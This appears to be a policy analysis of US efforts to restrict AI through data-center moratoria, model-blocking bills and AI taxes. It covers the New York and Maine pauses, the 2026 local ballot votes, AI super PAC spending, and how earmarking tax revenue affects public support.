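New York has one pause in force and a stricter one that its governor has not signed. The stricter pause is part of the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which the legislature passed on June 4 by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. For one year, it would halt new state permits for data centers with a peak load above 20 megawatts. The bill would also require environmental assessments, labor protections and separate electricity and water rates for the industry, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. An earlier bill would have paused new data centers for three years, according to Yonkers Times' *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for Data Center Moratorium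 Bill*.

Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, at first opposed any such pause. In May she said she was not talking about "a flat-out moratorium" and did not want to be "inhospitable" to a growing industry (Campbell 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause*). On July 14 she signed Executive Order No. 62, which imposed a milder moratorium than the legislature's. By October she had made it a centerpiece of her reelection campaign.

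Two law firms' summaries, DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) and Foley's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026), show how the order differs from the bill.

| | The legislature's bill | The governor's order |
|---|---|---|
| Size at which the pause applies | 20 megawatts | 50 megawatts |
| Length | One year | Until the state finishes an environmental review |
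| Projects it spares | Those already under construction | Those with a complete application to the state's environmental agency before July 14 |
| Lasting obligations | New utility rates, labor standards, renewable energy, money for host communities | None yet, but agencies must consider some |
| Status in early December 2026 | Passed, not signed | In force |

Hochul expected the pause to last about a year, but Foley points out that the order has no fixed deadline. It could outlast the pause in the bill. The order is also easier to end, because a governor can cancel an executive order without the legislature's approval. It does not affect local permits, so a project of any size can go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the state's environmental agency.

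Hochul's office called the bill complex and said it needed more work. It had not yet reached her on December 2, when supporters rallied to demand her signature (Dalban (2026), *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far*). Its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, had argued that the November election results strengthened the case for it (*Gonzalez renews data center bill push as Rochester discussion brings debate closer*, 2026).

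Hochul could act alone because a state agency already decided who got environmental permits. She could not have created a tax that way. Some pauses therefore have a political advantage over charges, at least where the government already licenses the activity. That advantage doesn't apply to frontier training, because no American agency issues permits for it.

The legislature's bill may also have made the order easier to accept, much as the threat of repealing a tax break helped Virginia's power tax. New York's pause could lead to charges on data centers, because the order requires regulators to consider making them pay in advance towards the grid and contribute to an insurance pool. The pool would protect other electricity customers from the cost of equipment that a data center no longer needed. It would not cover people harmed by AI systems.

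### Maine's veto

Maine nearly adopted a moratorium before New York did. Its legislature approved an 18-month pause on new data centers above 20 megawatts while a council studied their effects on the grid, electricity prices and the environment. Governor Janet Mills, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill in April after lawmakers refused to exempt a proposed project in the town of Jay, according to *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026). Jay had struggled since its mill closed (ABC News, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*, 2026). Lawmakers failed to override the veto, but the state ended its tax incentives for data centers and set up an advisory council.

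Lawmakers might have saved the pause by adding one exemption. The exemption would have weakened the measure, but probably not by much, since every other large project in the state would still have had to wait. Lawmakers may have feared that other towns would demand the same treatment. They may get another chance to pass a pause, because the governor-elect, Hannah Pingree, has also called for one.

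Data Center Watch reports that fourteen state legislatures had considered bills to restrict new data centers by July. Only New York's and Maine's passed a statewide pause, and neither pause became law. Virginia's power tax and Arizona's suspension of a tax break both became law. Charges therefore have the better record as state legislation, but two successes are too few to show that they are generally easier to pass. Both also had the advantage of being part of a state budget.

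### The votes of November 3

Opponents of data centers won 40 of the 41 local votes held on November 3, 2026, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot* (Bonatesta, 2026), an analysis for the election reference site Ballotpedia. Only half of those 40 results were bans or pauses.

| What voters did | Votes | States |
|---|---|---|
| Banned all data centers | 5 | California, Florida, Ohio |
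| Banned most or only large data centers | 12 | Kansas, Maine, Ohio |
| Paused development for six months | 3 | Maine |
| Tightened zoning, or refused to loosen it | 7 | Nevada, Ohio |
| Restricted projects in other ways | 4 | Ohio, Wisconsin |
| Opposed data centers in an advisory vote | 9 | Illinois, New Jersey, Ohio |
| Rejected a proposed review of industrial projects | 1 | North Dakota |

Unlike the nine advisory votes, the seven zoning votes have legal force, but four of them concerned separate pieces of land in one town, Wilmington, Ohio. The "other" restrictions include a rule in Janesville, Wisconsin, requiring voter approval for any development costing more than $450 million on a former factory site, where a developer wants to build a data center.

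News organizations gave different totals. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, and Bonatesta both count 41 measures in ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. Tom's Hardware gives 45 measures in *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, reports thirteen states, probably because she included votes on other dates. Opponents had won all six earlier local votes, and three more votes were due in December.

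The sources also classify the results differently. Trapnell lists five outright bans in Ohio, while Bonatesta counts three, perhaps because she treats a ban with narrow exceptions as partial. Mahoney (2026) says in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* that all but one of the votes banned construction or halted every planned facility. Bonatesta's breakdown shows this is wrong.

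In total, 77% of voters sided against data centers, Mahoney reports, and several Ohio bans passed with more than 70% of the vote. But citizens' petitions put more than half of the measures on the ballot, so the votes took place largely where opponents had already organized. An October poll by Bowling Green State University suggests that opposition extends beyond those places, at least in Ohio, where 71% favored a temporary ban on new construction.

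None of the 41 measures taxed data centers. The closest was in Perry, Ohio, which now requires developers who want certain tax incentives to give the community financial guarantees. The votes therefore show that local bans can pass easily, but they don't show that voters would have rejected a local tax.

### What Congress has considered

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new data centers. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligent AI. Congress has passed neither. Sanders and Casar also sponsored two of the most ambitious AI taxes of 2026, which are no closer to becoming law. Both the taxes and the prohibitions lack support outside the left of the Democratic Party, so switching from one to the other would probably not have helped much.

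Other proposals would let the government stop particular models instead of halting a whole activity. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three of them, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. Stan's *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (2026) describes another bill, which Senate negotiators were drafting in September.

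| Proposal | Who is behind it | What the government could stop | Stronger state laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Dangerous models | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Dangerous models, and any advanced model released without approval | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Dangerous models, and capabilities that grow too fast | Remain |
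| Senate draft | Sens. John Thune and Ted Cruz (Republicans), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | Release of certain unsafe models | Overridden |

None of these had become law by December 4.

A law that lets an official block AI models is easier to vote for than a ban because it forbids nothing when it passes. Legislators leave the unpopular decision to the official, who may never make it. How strict the law is in practice therefore depends on who holds the office. A regulator who cared mainly about staying ahead of China could leave the power unused for years.

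Laws also differ in what happens if the regulator does nothing. Suppose a company finishes a model in March and the regulator can't decide whether it is safe. If the law only lets the government block models, the company can release the model in March. If the law requires approval first, as the MONITOR Act would, the company has to wait. An understaffed regulator would make the first kind of law weaker and the second kind stricter.

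Blocking a release doesn't necessarily slow development, because the company could still use the model internally, including to help build its successor. The SAFE AI Act goes further and comes closest of the four to slowing frontier training, because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. However, most of its measures wouldn't start for 18 months. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

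The Senate talks are the most surprising part of this record, because Thune is the majority leader and Cruz chairs the committee that oversees the Commerce Department. No AI tax has had such senior Republicans negotiating its terms. Their draft would require developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. It would also let the government block certain models, though a company could challenge the decision in federal court. If charges had a large advantage with market-minded legislators, Republican leaders should have been discussing a tax or an insurance mandate before a power to block models.

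This evidence is thin. Reuters relied on two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks. The negotiators had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. Cruz had also canceled a committee session on the bill before the August recess. The draft would override state AI laws, which may be much of its appeal to Republicans and AI companies. States could therefore lose strict rules they had already passed, even if the federal government never used its new power.

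### Why local bans pass more easily

Data centers cause problems that their neighbors notice. Trapnell lists demand for water and electricity, noise from cooling systems and generators, and the large amount of land each site occupies. An organizer who knocked on doors in northern Florida before the election told Mahoney that people almost always brought up utility bills and data centers. The risks from a dangerous AI model, by contrast, are spread across the world, and many people doubt that they exist.

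Most of the people who gain from a data center live somewhere else, including the company's shareholders and the users of its products. The town may get construction work and property tax, but fairly few permanent jobs. Where the local gains are large, a ban is harder to pass. Local support for the project in Jay was strong enough to defeat a statewide pause, and Loudoun County, Virginia, which collects large tax revenue from data centers, has much more to lose from a ban than a town that collects none.

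Local governments also already have the powers they need, because they decide what people may build and where. In many places, residents can also put a question on the ballot. Compliance is easy to check because a building that uses 25 megawatts is hard to hide. A national limit on training would require Congress to create new powers and a way to measure the computing used.

Technology companies and their allies argue that blocking data centers would "cede ground to China", as ABC News puts it. This argument has little force in a small Ohio town, whose decision can't noticeably affect competition with China. The town avoids the noise and higher bills, and the rest of the country loses almost nothing because the company can build elsewhere. Under a national pause, companies couldn't build anywhere in the country, so Congress would have to accept the full loss.

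States fall in between. A statewide pause is likely to cover at least one place that wants a data center, as Maine's did. Pauses are easier to pass where the industry is small, and ABC News notes that New York had not attracted the biggest sites. In Virginia, which has far more to lose, the governor defended the industry's tax break.

Politicians are paying attention to local anger. Data Center Watch notes that candidates in several states blamed their defeats on their support for controversial projects. This may help explain why Hochul changed her mind within two months. Ruddock cautions that a single issue rarely decides a statewide election.

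### What the bans stop

Local bans pass easily partly because companies can build elsewhere, which also means the bans do little to slow AI. If bans forced companies to move 10% of the data centers planned for one year, and each move took six months, the country would end the year with about 5% less new capacity than planned and catch up by the following summer. Frontier AI could be delayed even less, because companies can give their most important training runs priority on the capacity they have.

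Training is also among the easiest kinds of computing to move. A training run can take place almost anywhere with enough power, while a service that answers users may need to be near them to respond quickly. Some owners can avoid a ban without moving, by building two 49-megawatt sites in New York instead of one 98-megawatt site, although Foley warns that the legislature's 20-megawatt threshold could later cover such sites. Splitting a site is less useful for the largest training runs, which need huge numbers of chips working closely together, so developers of frontier models are more likely to choose another state.

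Critics of tighter rules warn that New York could lose investment in this way. For someone who wants to slow AI, this means the pause may only change where companies build. The order is less than five months old, so it is too early to tell how many projects will move. By May, companies had asked to connect nearly 12 gigawatts of data centers to the state's grid, equal to about 240 sites of 50 megawatts each. But companies often request more connections than they will use, so the pause is probably holding back much less than that.

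The bans also exempt existing data centers, as the theory of instrument choice predicts. More than 130 already operate in New York and can keep running. Their owners might gain, because a shortage of new sites lets them charge more for space. If the shortage spread, companies would have to offer more money to the towns that still accepted data centers. For the industry, many scattered bans would then work much like a tax on new sites, with the revenue going to towns without bans.

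To slow companies down significantly, pauses would have to cover the places where they most want to build, which is now plausible. Georgia's governor-elect, Keisha Lance Bottoms, has called for a statewide pause, and Ruddock describes Georgia as an epicenter of new construction. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa urged the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could meet and pass restrictions. The legislature meets in January 2027, so she may ask for those restrictions without pausing construction first.

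Pauses in both states at once would leave companies with fewer good alternatives. Companies could still build in other states or abroad, but finding enough power there could take years. The pauses would also cost landowners, builders, utilities and local treasuries much more than New York's pause does. Bottoms and Hinojosa would therefore face some of the resistance that has stopped a national pause.

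## Does industry fight charges less than prohibitions?

AI taxes would get through legislatures more easily if companies fought them less fiercely than bans. But a tax that would slow AI meets nearly the same objections as a ban, even though a company can pay the tax and carry on. Some leaders of AI companies do speak in favor of taxes, but mostly of taxes that would share out AI's wealth without slowing AI much.

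### The case against a compute tax

ITIF bases its case largely on productivity, how much workers produce in an hour. American productivity often grew by more than 3% a year in the 1960s, but the Congressional Budget Office projects only 1.4% a year from 2025 to 2035. ITIF expects AI to help close that gap and a compute tax to hinder this. It argues that the tax would raise costs for companies that already use AI to develop drugs or detect fraud, and would discourage small firms from adopting AI at all.

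ITIF also predicts that a US tax would send investment abroad. Companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico, and the United Arab Emirates has long wanted to become a data-center hub. The tax would then weaken American leadership but barely slow AI worldwide.

ITIF also responds to people who want the tax because they expect machines to replace workers and shrink the tax base. It calculates that if workers received about 57% of national income, their share would have to fall by 5 percentage points in one year before tax revenue declined. Over the past 73 years, the share has fallen by about 0.1 percentage points a year. This is a good reply to people who think the tax base is already disappearing, but a weaker one to those who expect AI to differ from earlier machines.

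Reason Foundation adds that a compute tax is blunt. Governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but computing contributes to medical advances and translation as well as to the automation of office jobs. According to PYMNTS, the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo has made a similar objection and warned that heavy taxes could push AI development overseas. In a Tax Foundation commentary, *Sam Altman, Mark Cuban and Elizabeth Warren are wrong*, Muresiano (2026) objects that special taxes on tokens or compute would reverse a long shift from taxing a few goods towards taxing income and consumption broadly.

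Opponents can use most of these arguments against a ban too.

| Objection to a compute tax | Does it also count against a ban or pause? |
|---|---|
| AI investment would move abroad | Yes, and opponents of data-center pauses say so |
| Useful applications would arrive later | Yes, probably more so, because nobody could pay to continue |
| It would hit harmless computing too | Yes for a data-center ban, less for a cap on the largest training runs |
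| The tax base isn't shrinking | No |
| Taxes should be broad and simple | No |

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs his party's House commission on AI, said a blanket moratorium on data centers would "hand AI over to China" (Long and Webb 2026, *'I wouldn't call it panic'*). Senator Mike Rounds made much the same objection to AI taxes. ITIF connects the two when it argues that a tax would drive investment abroad, since its evidence is that companies have started looking abroad in response to American resistance to data centers.

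The two objections that apply only to taxes mostly interest tax specialists, while nearly everyone in Congress cares about competition with China, which is an argument against both taxes and bans.

Free-market groups do accept some charges. Reason Foundation suggests that if AI greatly reduced the demand for labor, governments could tax AI services when consumers buy them or change how they tax profits. The Tax Foundation commentary opposes special tax breaks for data centers. As in Arizona, appearing market-friendly seems to help a measure only if it treats AI like other industries.

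### The taxes that AI companies support

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the inequality he expected from AI would justify "a more robust tax policy", perhaps one aimed at AI companies in particular. He supported such taxes as redistribution, and warned other billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the policy they would get "a bad version designed by a mob". He called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable", because rival companies and then authoritarian countries would carry on. He also criticized both data-center bans and badly designed wealth taxes, saying they would not address the real concerns.

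Amodei's proposals became more specific in June. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* suggested that if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains could pay for a universal basic income. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) describes a plan Anthropic published the same day, with responses to three levels of disruption: 5% unemployment, 10% unemployment and an "unprecedented" level. Unemployment was 4.3% at the time, and the plan reserved basic income and public ownership of shares for the last level. A tax that starts only after AI has displaced many workers can't slow the AI that displaced them.

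Anthropic wanted the government to have a power to block model releases now and a tax later, if at all. In a June essay, Amodei called for independent testing of every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could then block the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks. By September he was asking AI companies to slow down, which he had thought unworkable in January.

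Sam Altman of OpenAI has supported taxes on AI wealth for longer. His 2021 essay "Moore's Law for Everything" proposed taxing large companies 2.5% of their market value each year, payable in shares, with the proceeds going to citizens. The essay led to an invitation to discuss the subject with the tax economist Bill Gale, and GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI* records their discussion.

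OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) was less definite. It said that governments "could" raise taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or lasting returns from AI, and explore taxes related to automated labor (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The stated reason was that AI might erode the taxes that fund Social Security and Medicaid, according to Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026). The paper also proposed a public wealth fund, partly seeded by AI companies.

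Altman met Senator Bernie Sanders that spring to discuss giving the public a stake in AI companies, but their plans differed widely. Industry sources quoted by Fortune (2026) expected companies to donate between 1% and 5% of their shares, while Sanders wanted to require them to give up 50%. For a company worth $500 billion, the donation would be worth $5 billion to $25 billion, while Sanders's tax would take $250 billion. Altman's 2021 proposal would have taken $12.5 billion from such a company every year.

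Altman has changed his position on prohibitions too. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models, but in 2025 he warned senators against requiring government approval before release. In September 2026 he backed Amodei's call for a slowdown.

None of these taxes would fall directly on training. A higher corporate tax rate would have cost OpenAI and Anthropic nothing in 2025, when neither made a profit. They would pay more once they became profitable, but a company can reduce its taxable profit by spending more on research.

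### Investors, cloud companies and chipmakers

Venture investors disagree. Vinod Khosla told Fortune (2026) that AI would shift income sharply from labor to capital, and has called for large tax cuts for workers. David Sacks, who was a venture investor before he advised the White House on AI, called the Sanders plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded one of the largest venture capital firms, have spent heavily to keep regulation light.

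The companies that build data centers seem more willing to pay a limited cost than to stop building. In March 2026 technology companies signed voluntary pledges with the White House to build, bring or buy the power for their projects, so that other customers would not pay for it. Most Republicans preferred these pledges to a pause. When New York announced its pause in July, the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer told Long and Webb that the industry's real worry was "the precedent". This is some of the clearest evidence that companies prefer a charge, but this charge lets them grow as fast as they can find electricity.

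Chipmakers lose sales under any effective limit. Nvidia called the Biden administration's 2025 plan to restrict exports of AI chips "misguided". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants tighter export controls, which would make chips scarcer for the company's Chinese competitors without reducing its own supply. He argues that democracies need a lead over authoritarian countries, but Anthropic and Nvidia also have opposite financial interests on this issue.

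### The money in the 2026 elections

Federal lobbying reports can't show whether companies fight taxes harder than bans. A company has to report its total lobbying spending and the issues and bills it lobbied on, but not how much it spent on each bill or which side it took. Election filings are more useful because they name the candidates a group supported or opposed.

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, dominated AI-related political spending in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future was founded in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a network created by the cryptocurrency industry. Public First appeared a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to NOTUS. The super PACs' filings show $80.8 million raised over the whole election cycle, and part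 of the difference may have gone to an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation under one national law | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Spent on congressional races | $37.6 million | About $41 million |
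| Spent on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

The $37.6 million comes from *Leading the Future*, Citation Needed's online tracker of election filings. Subtracting it from the $79 million that AI super PACs spent in total, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives the approximate figure of $41 million. Public First's side was already ahead in June, by nearly $28 million to $22 million, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei gave $1 million to Public First. Anthropic gave millions more to a related nonprofit on the condition that it not use the money for elections, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

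The AI industry is divided over regulation. People connected with two of the leading AI companies paid for opposing campaigns, and the side that wanted stronger rules probably spent more.

The networks put more than two-fifths of their primary spending into the contest over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman running for Congress. Bores co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, which requires large AI developers to be open about their safety practices but neither taxes nor bans AI. Leading the Future made its largest attack on a politician known for this fairly mild law, so industry evidently resists measures much milder than a heavy tax or a pause.

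### Did the spending work?

In March, all three House candidates Leading the Future backed in Republican primaries won, with at least $500,000 of support each, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reports. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not get a clearly friendlier member of Congress. Spending does not explain the result well, because Bores had received more outside AI money than his opponents had spent against him. Bores said the money "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

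As of July, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) found no clear case of a candidate winning or losing on AI alone. Leading the Future then mostly avoided close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. The network finished with just over $20 million unspent, which suggests its leaders doubted whether more visible AI money would help their candidates.

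The most it spent on a close general election was about $5 million, which two of its groups used to support Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in close races also lost. According to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), some of them would have lost anyway because it was a strong year for Democrats, who won control of Congress.

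A super PAC's win rate is a poor measure of its influence because the PAC can raise it by supporting candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*).

Spending can still influence Congress without deciding elections. White argues that much of the crypto groups' power came from legislators' fear of them, which the November losses should reduce. A super PAC can be worth the money even if it only slightly lowers the chance of an expensive law. Under Greg Casar's bill, a company with $10 billion of AI revenue would owe at least $300 million a year. Leading the Future's $37.6 million is about an eighth of that, so it would be worth spending for this company alone if it cut the chance of a single year's tax by 13 percentage points.

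There is little sign, though, that the network's money stopped federal AI taxes. Most Republicans already opposed such taxes, and no proposal for one came near a vote. In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### One law against many

The network's main policy goal is federal preemption. According to Citation Needed, the network seeks a single federal framework that would override stronger state rules on subjects such as consumer protection and liability. Stan (2026) writes in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that AI super PACs also wanted to punish legislators who pushed for state rules.

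Federal preemption is attractive to companies because it can override state charges and prohibitions together. Suppose one state makes AI developers strictly liable for harm, another requires them to carry $1 billion of insurance, and a third forbids the release of untested models. A federal law that reserved the regulation of AI models to Congress could override all three, and companies would have to win only one legislative fight.

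A federal preemption law would most threaten state measures that target frontier AI directly. It would be less likely to affect electricity taxes or town zoning rules, so Virginia's power tax and the Ohio data-center bans might well survive unless Congress wrote the law very broadly.

So far Congress has not agreed to preempt state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a larger bill. President Trump signed an executive order against "burdensome" state rules that December, but an order can't repeal a state's laws. The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would pair preemption with the power to block models. A company might accept that trade if it feared unpredictable lawsuits more than a federal regulator.

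Not all AI companies treat state laws as a threat. Anthropic helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois while asking for a federal standard.

### Do firms prefer limits to taxes?

Buchanan and Tullock argued that firms prefer a limit to a tax when the limit lets them keep the extra profit from scarcity. The closest AI equivalent was the slowdown Amodei proposed in September, under which companies would have paid the government nothing. Anthropic's wish for mandatory testing before any new tax also fits their argument, since a company with a large safety team can pass such tests more easily than a newcomer. But Amodei would presumably want both measures if he simply believed advanced AI was dangerous, so we can't tell from his support which motive matters more.

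The theory fits venture investors fairly well, because their firms own stakes in many young companies, which would gain little from rules that protect established ones. It explains the split between developers less well. Under the theory, companies behind the leader should be the most willing to accept limits on training, but OpenAI and Anthropic both have models at the frontier, and people connected with them funded opposite sides.

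No company has yet had to choose between a cap on training and a tax that would reduce training by the same amount. The taxes that AI companies have accepted are small, voluntary or far in the future, and the limits they have accepted mostly allow them to keep training. Whether they accept a measure seems to depend more on how much it would cost them than on whether it is a charge or a prohibition.

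## Does earmarking revenue for safety research make a charge easier to pass?

Sponsors of an AI tax can try to win votes by earmarking the revenue, which means reserving it for a named purpose. For people who want to slow frontier AI, the obvious purpose is safety research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control and how to test whether they are dangerous. Experience with carbon taxes suggests that a good earmark can raise support considerably. But safety research has few people to campaign for it, and it costs so little that a tiny levy could fund it.

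### Why a promise about the money might help

One argument for earmarking is that many voters don't trust the government with money. In a German experiment, Woerner, Imai and colleagues (2023), in *How to Increase Public Support for Carbon Pricing*, asked participants whether they were confident that their government would use taxpayers' money wisely. About 52% disagreed and 22% agreed. People who feel this way may expect the revenue from any new tax to be wasted, and with an earmark they can see what it is meant to fund. Earmarking can also make the tax seem more likely to work. A voter who doubts that higher gasoline prices make people drive less may still expect new railways funded by the tax to cut pollution.

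The other argument for earmarking is that it gives the tax organized supporters. Whoever would receive the revenue has a reason to lobby for the tax, as the unions did for Greg Casar's jobs program, and will notice if a later legislature tries to repeal it.

### What people say, and how they vote with their own money

Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues surveyed 40,680 people in 20 countries in 2021 and 2022 for *Fighting Climate Change* (2024), the largest study of the subject. They asked about carbon taxes with ten different uses for the revenue, and about a tax on fossil fuels with no stated use. The table gives the percentage in favor for some of these taxes.

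| Use of the revenue | Average of 12 high-income countries | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental infrastructure | 63% | 58% |
| Subsidies for low-carbon technology | 63% | 56% |
| Lower personal income taxes | 57% | 49% |
| Cash for the poorest households | 54% | 47% |
| A smaller public deficit | 48% | 49% |
| Equal cash payments to all households | 38% | 38% |
| Lower corporate income taxes | 37% | 31% |
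| Not stated | 36% | 36% |

Spending the money on the problem that the tax was meant to solve made it far more popular. (About a third of respondents typically took neither side on a policy, so 38% support does not mean 62% opposition.)

In the same high-income countries, 43% supported a ban on combustion-engine cars. The carbon tax was less popular than that ban when its revenue funded equal cash payments, and much more popular when it funded green infrastructure. The comparison is rough, because banning ordinary cars would disrupt most people's lives more than a moderate carbon tax would. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also compared a ban with a charge on the same activity. Respondents in several EU countries preferred a ban on buying combustion-engine cars to a penalty of €10,000 or €100,000 for buying one, perhaps because rich people could pay the penalty and buy the car anyway.

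Survey respondents don't have to pay the taxes they support, so Woerner and colleagues had 1,100 Germans vote with real money at stake. Participants could buy up to two imaginary products at €3 each, and the experimenters would pay them €7 for the first and €5 for the second. For each purchase, the experimenters bought fewer carbon offsets, which added 60 kilograms of real carbon dioxide emissions. A carbon price of €50 a tonne would double the price of each product to €6. Participants voted on whether to impose it under five different uses of the revenue.

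The carbon price got 47.3% of the vote when the revenue went to the general federal budget. Earmarking the revenue for climate projects raised support to 62.6%. Cash payments raised it further, to 68.8% for equal shares of the revenue and 73.1% for a fixed payment in advance.

The international survey found the opposite ranking, even in Germany, where 61% of respondents supported a carbon tax that funded green infrastructure and 31% supported one that funded equal payments. Davide Pace, one of the experimenters, explains the difference in LMU Munich's *How to Increase Public Support for Carbon Pricing with Revenue Recycling?* (2025) by arguing that people who have to put their own money at stake prefer schemes that pay them. The two studies also described the taxes differently, which may account for part of the difference. Still, even if safety research polls well as a use for AI taxes, voters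 may prefer payments to themselves.

Other research supports the general finding. Unterguggenberger, Dreoni and Klenert (2026) reviewed 23 papers with about 60,000 participants and found that how the revenue was used was the design feature that most often made a carbon price more acceptable. Cash payments, tax cuts and green investment all helped. However, in another German experiment, by Bohmann, Felder and colleagues (2026), telling people who would gain and lose from a carbon tax increased support only when the tax returned enough of the revenue.

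None of these studies covered AI. The closest AI poll is Verasight's, in which a tax with a dividend was the most popular of seven policies. The poll did not test the same tax with other uses for the money.

### Three votes in Washington State

Washington's voters have decided on carbon pricing three times, with different plans for the revenue.

| | 2016 | 2018 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Adopt a carbon tax? | Adopt a carbon fee? | Repeal the carbon market? |
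| Use of the revenue | Cuts in other taxes | Clean energy, water, forests and affected communities | Climate programs |
| Voted for carbon pricing | 40.75% | 43.44% | 62.02% |
| Voted against it | 59.25% | 56.56% | 37.98% |

The figures all come from the state's returns, as published in Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax (2016)* and The Spokesman-Review's *Initiative 1631, Carbon fee* and *Election Measures* (2024). The 2024 figures are from a nearly complete count.

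The 2016 tax was revenue-neutral, which might have pleased conservatives, but it provided no money for the projects environmental groups wanted. The television station KING 5 reported that several major environmental groups opposed it, saying it took the wrong approach. The 2018 fee had an earmark and those groups' support, and won a share of the vote 2.7 percentage points higher.

That small gain could understate the earmark's effect. Opponents had about $31 million in 2018, against roughly $3 million in 2016, and Sightline Institute (2018) notes that no initiative in the state had ever succeeded against so much money. But 2018 was also a good year for Democrats, and the fee would have started at $15 a tonne, while the earlier tax would have reached $25 in its second year. With so many differences, the gain can't be credited to the earmark alone.

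Carbon pricing did much better in 2024, but this time voters were asked whether to repeal it, not whether to adopt it. The legislature had created the carbon market in 2021 without a popular vote, and by 2024 it had raised billions of dollars for climate programs, as Cornfield reported for the Washington State Standard. In all three elections the majority voted "no", which each time kept the existing law. On the 2024 ballot, 64% also voted against repealing the state's capital gains tax, so the carbon market was not a special case.

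The defenders of Washington's climate law in 2024 included unions, climate groups, Amazon, Microsoft and even oil and gas companies, according to Canary Media's *Washington voters uphold the state’s pioneering climate law*. They raised $16.4 million, while the group behind the repeal effort raised $9.4 million. This fits the argument that people who benefit from a charge will protect it, although some of the companies may have cared more about keeping rules they had already planned around.

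The Washington votes suggest that earmarking the revenue from an AI levy would help more with keeping the levy in place than with passing it. They also suggest that sponsors should go to a legislature first.

### Who would get the money from AI taxes

AI tax proposals mostly promise money for jobs, public services or direct payments. Greg Casar's H.R. 10044 would fund public jobs. Virginia's lawmakers combined their power tax with rebates for electricity customers, though the money for the rebates came from a different source. Under Bernie Sanders's bill, the government's fund of AI shares would pay out 5% of its value each year for direct payments and other measures such as health care, education and housing, according to the *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary*. A $1 trillion fund would pay out $50 billion a year, or about $150 per American if all of it went to direct payments.

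None of the five federal taxes described earlier would reserve money for safety research, model testing or an AI regulator. Sanders's commission would have to promote public safety, but it would do so through its votes as a shareholder.

Faivre and Cen argue for a tax that pays for oversight, because states and Congress keep writing AI rules that someone has to enforce, and annual budgets depend on political priorities that can shift. They point to tobacco, where fees on manufacturers help pay for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

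Advocates have also tried to fund safety research without a tax. In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began asking Republicans to put a 25% tax credit for AI security research into their budget reconciliation bill, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). To qualify, a company would have to spend more on the research than in the previous year and publish its findings. The credit was probably easier to ask of Republicans than a levy, but it would make AI development slightly cheaper.

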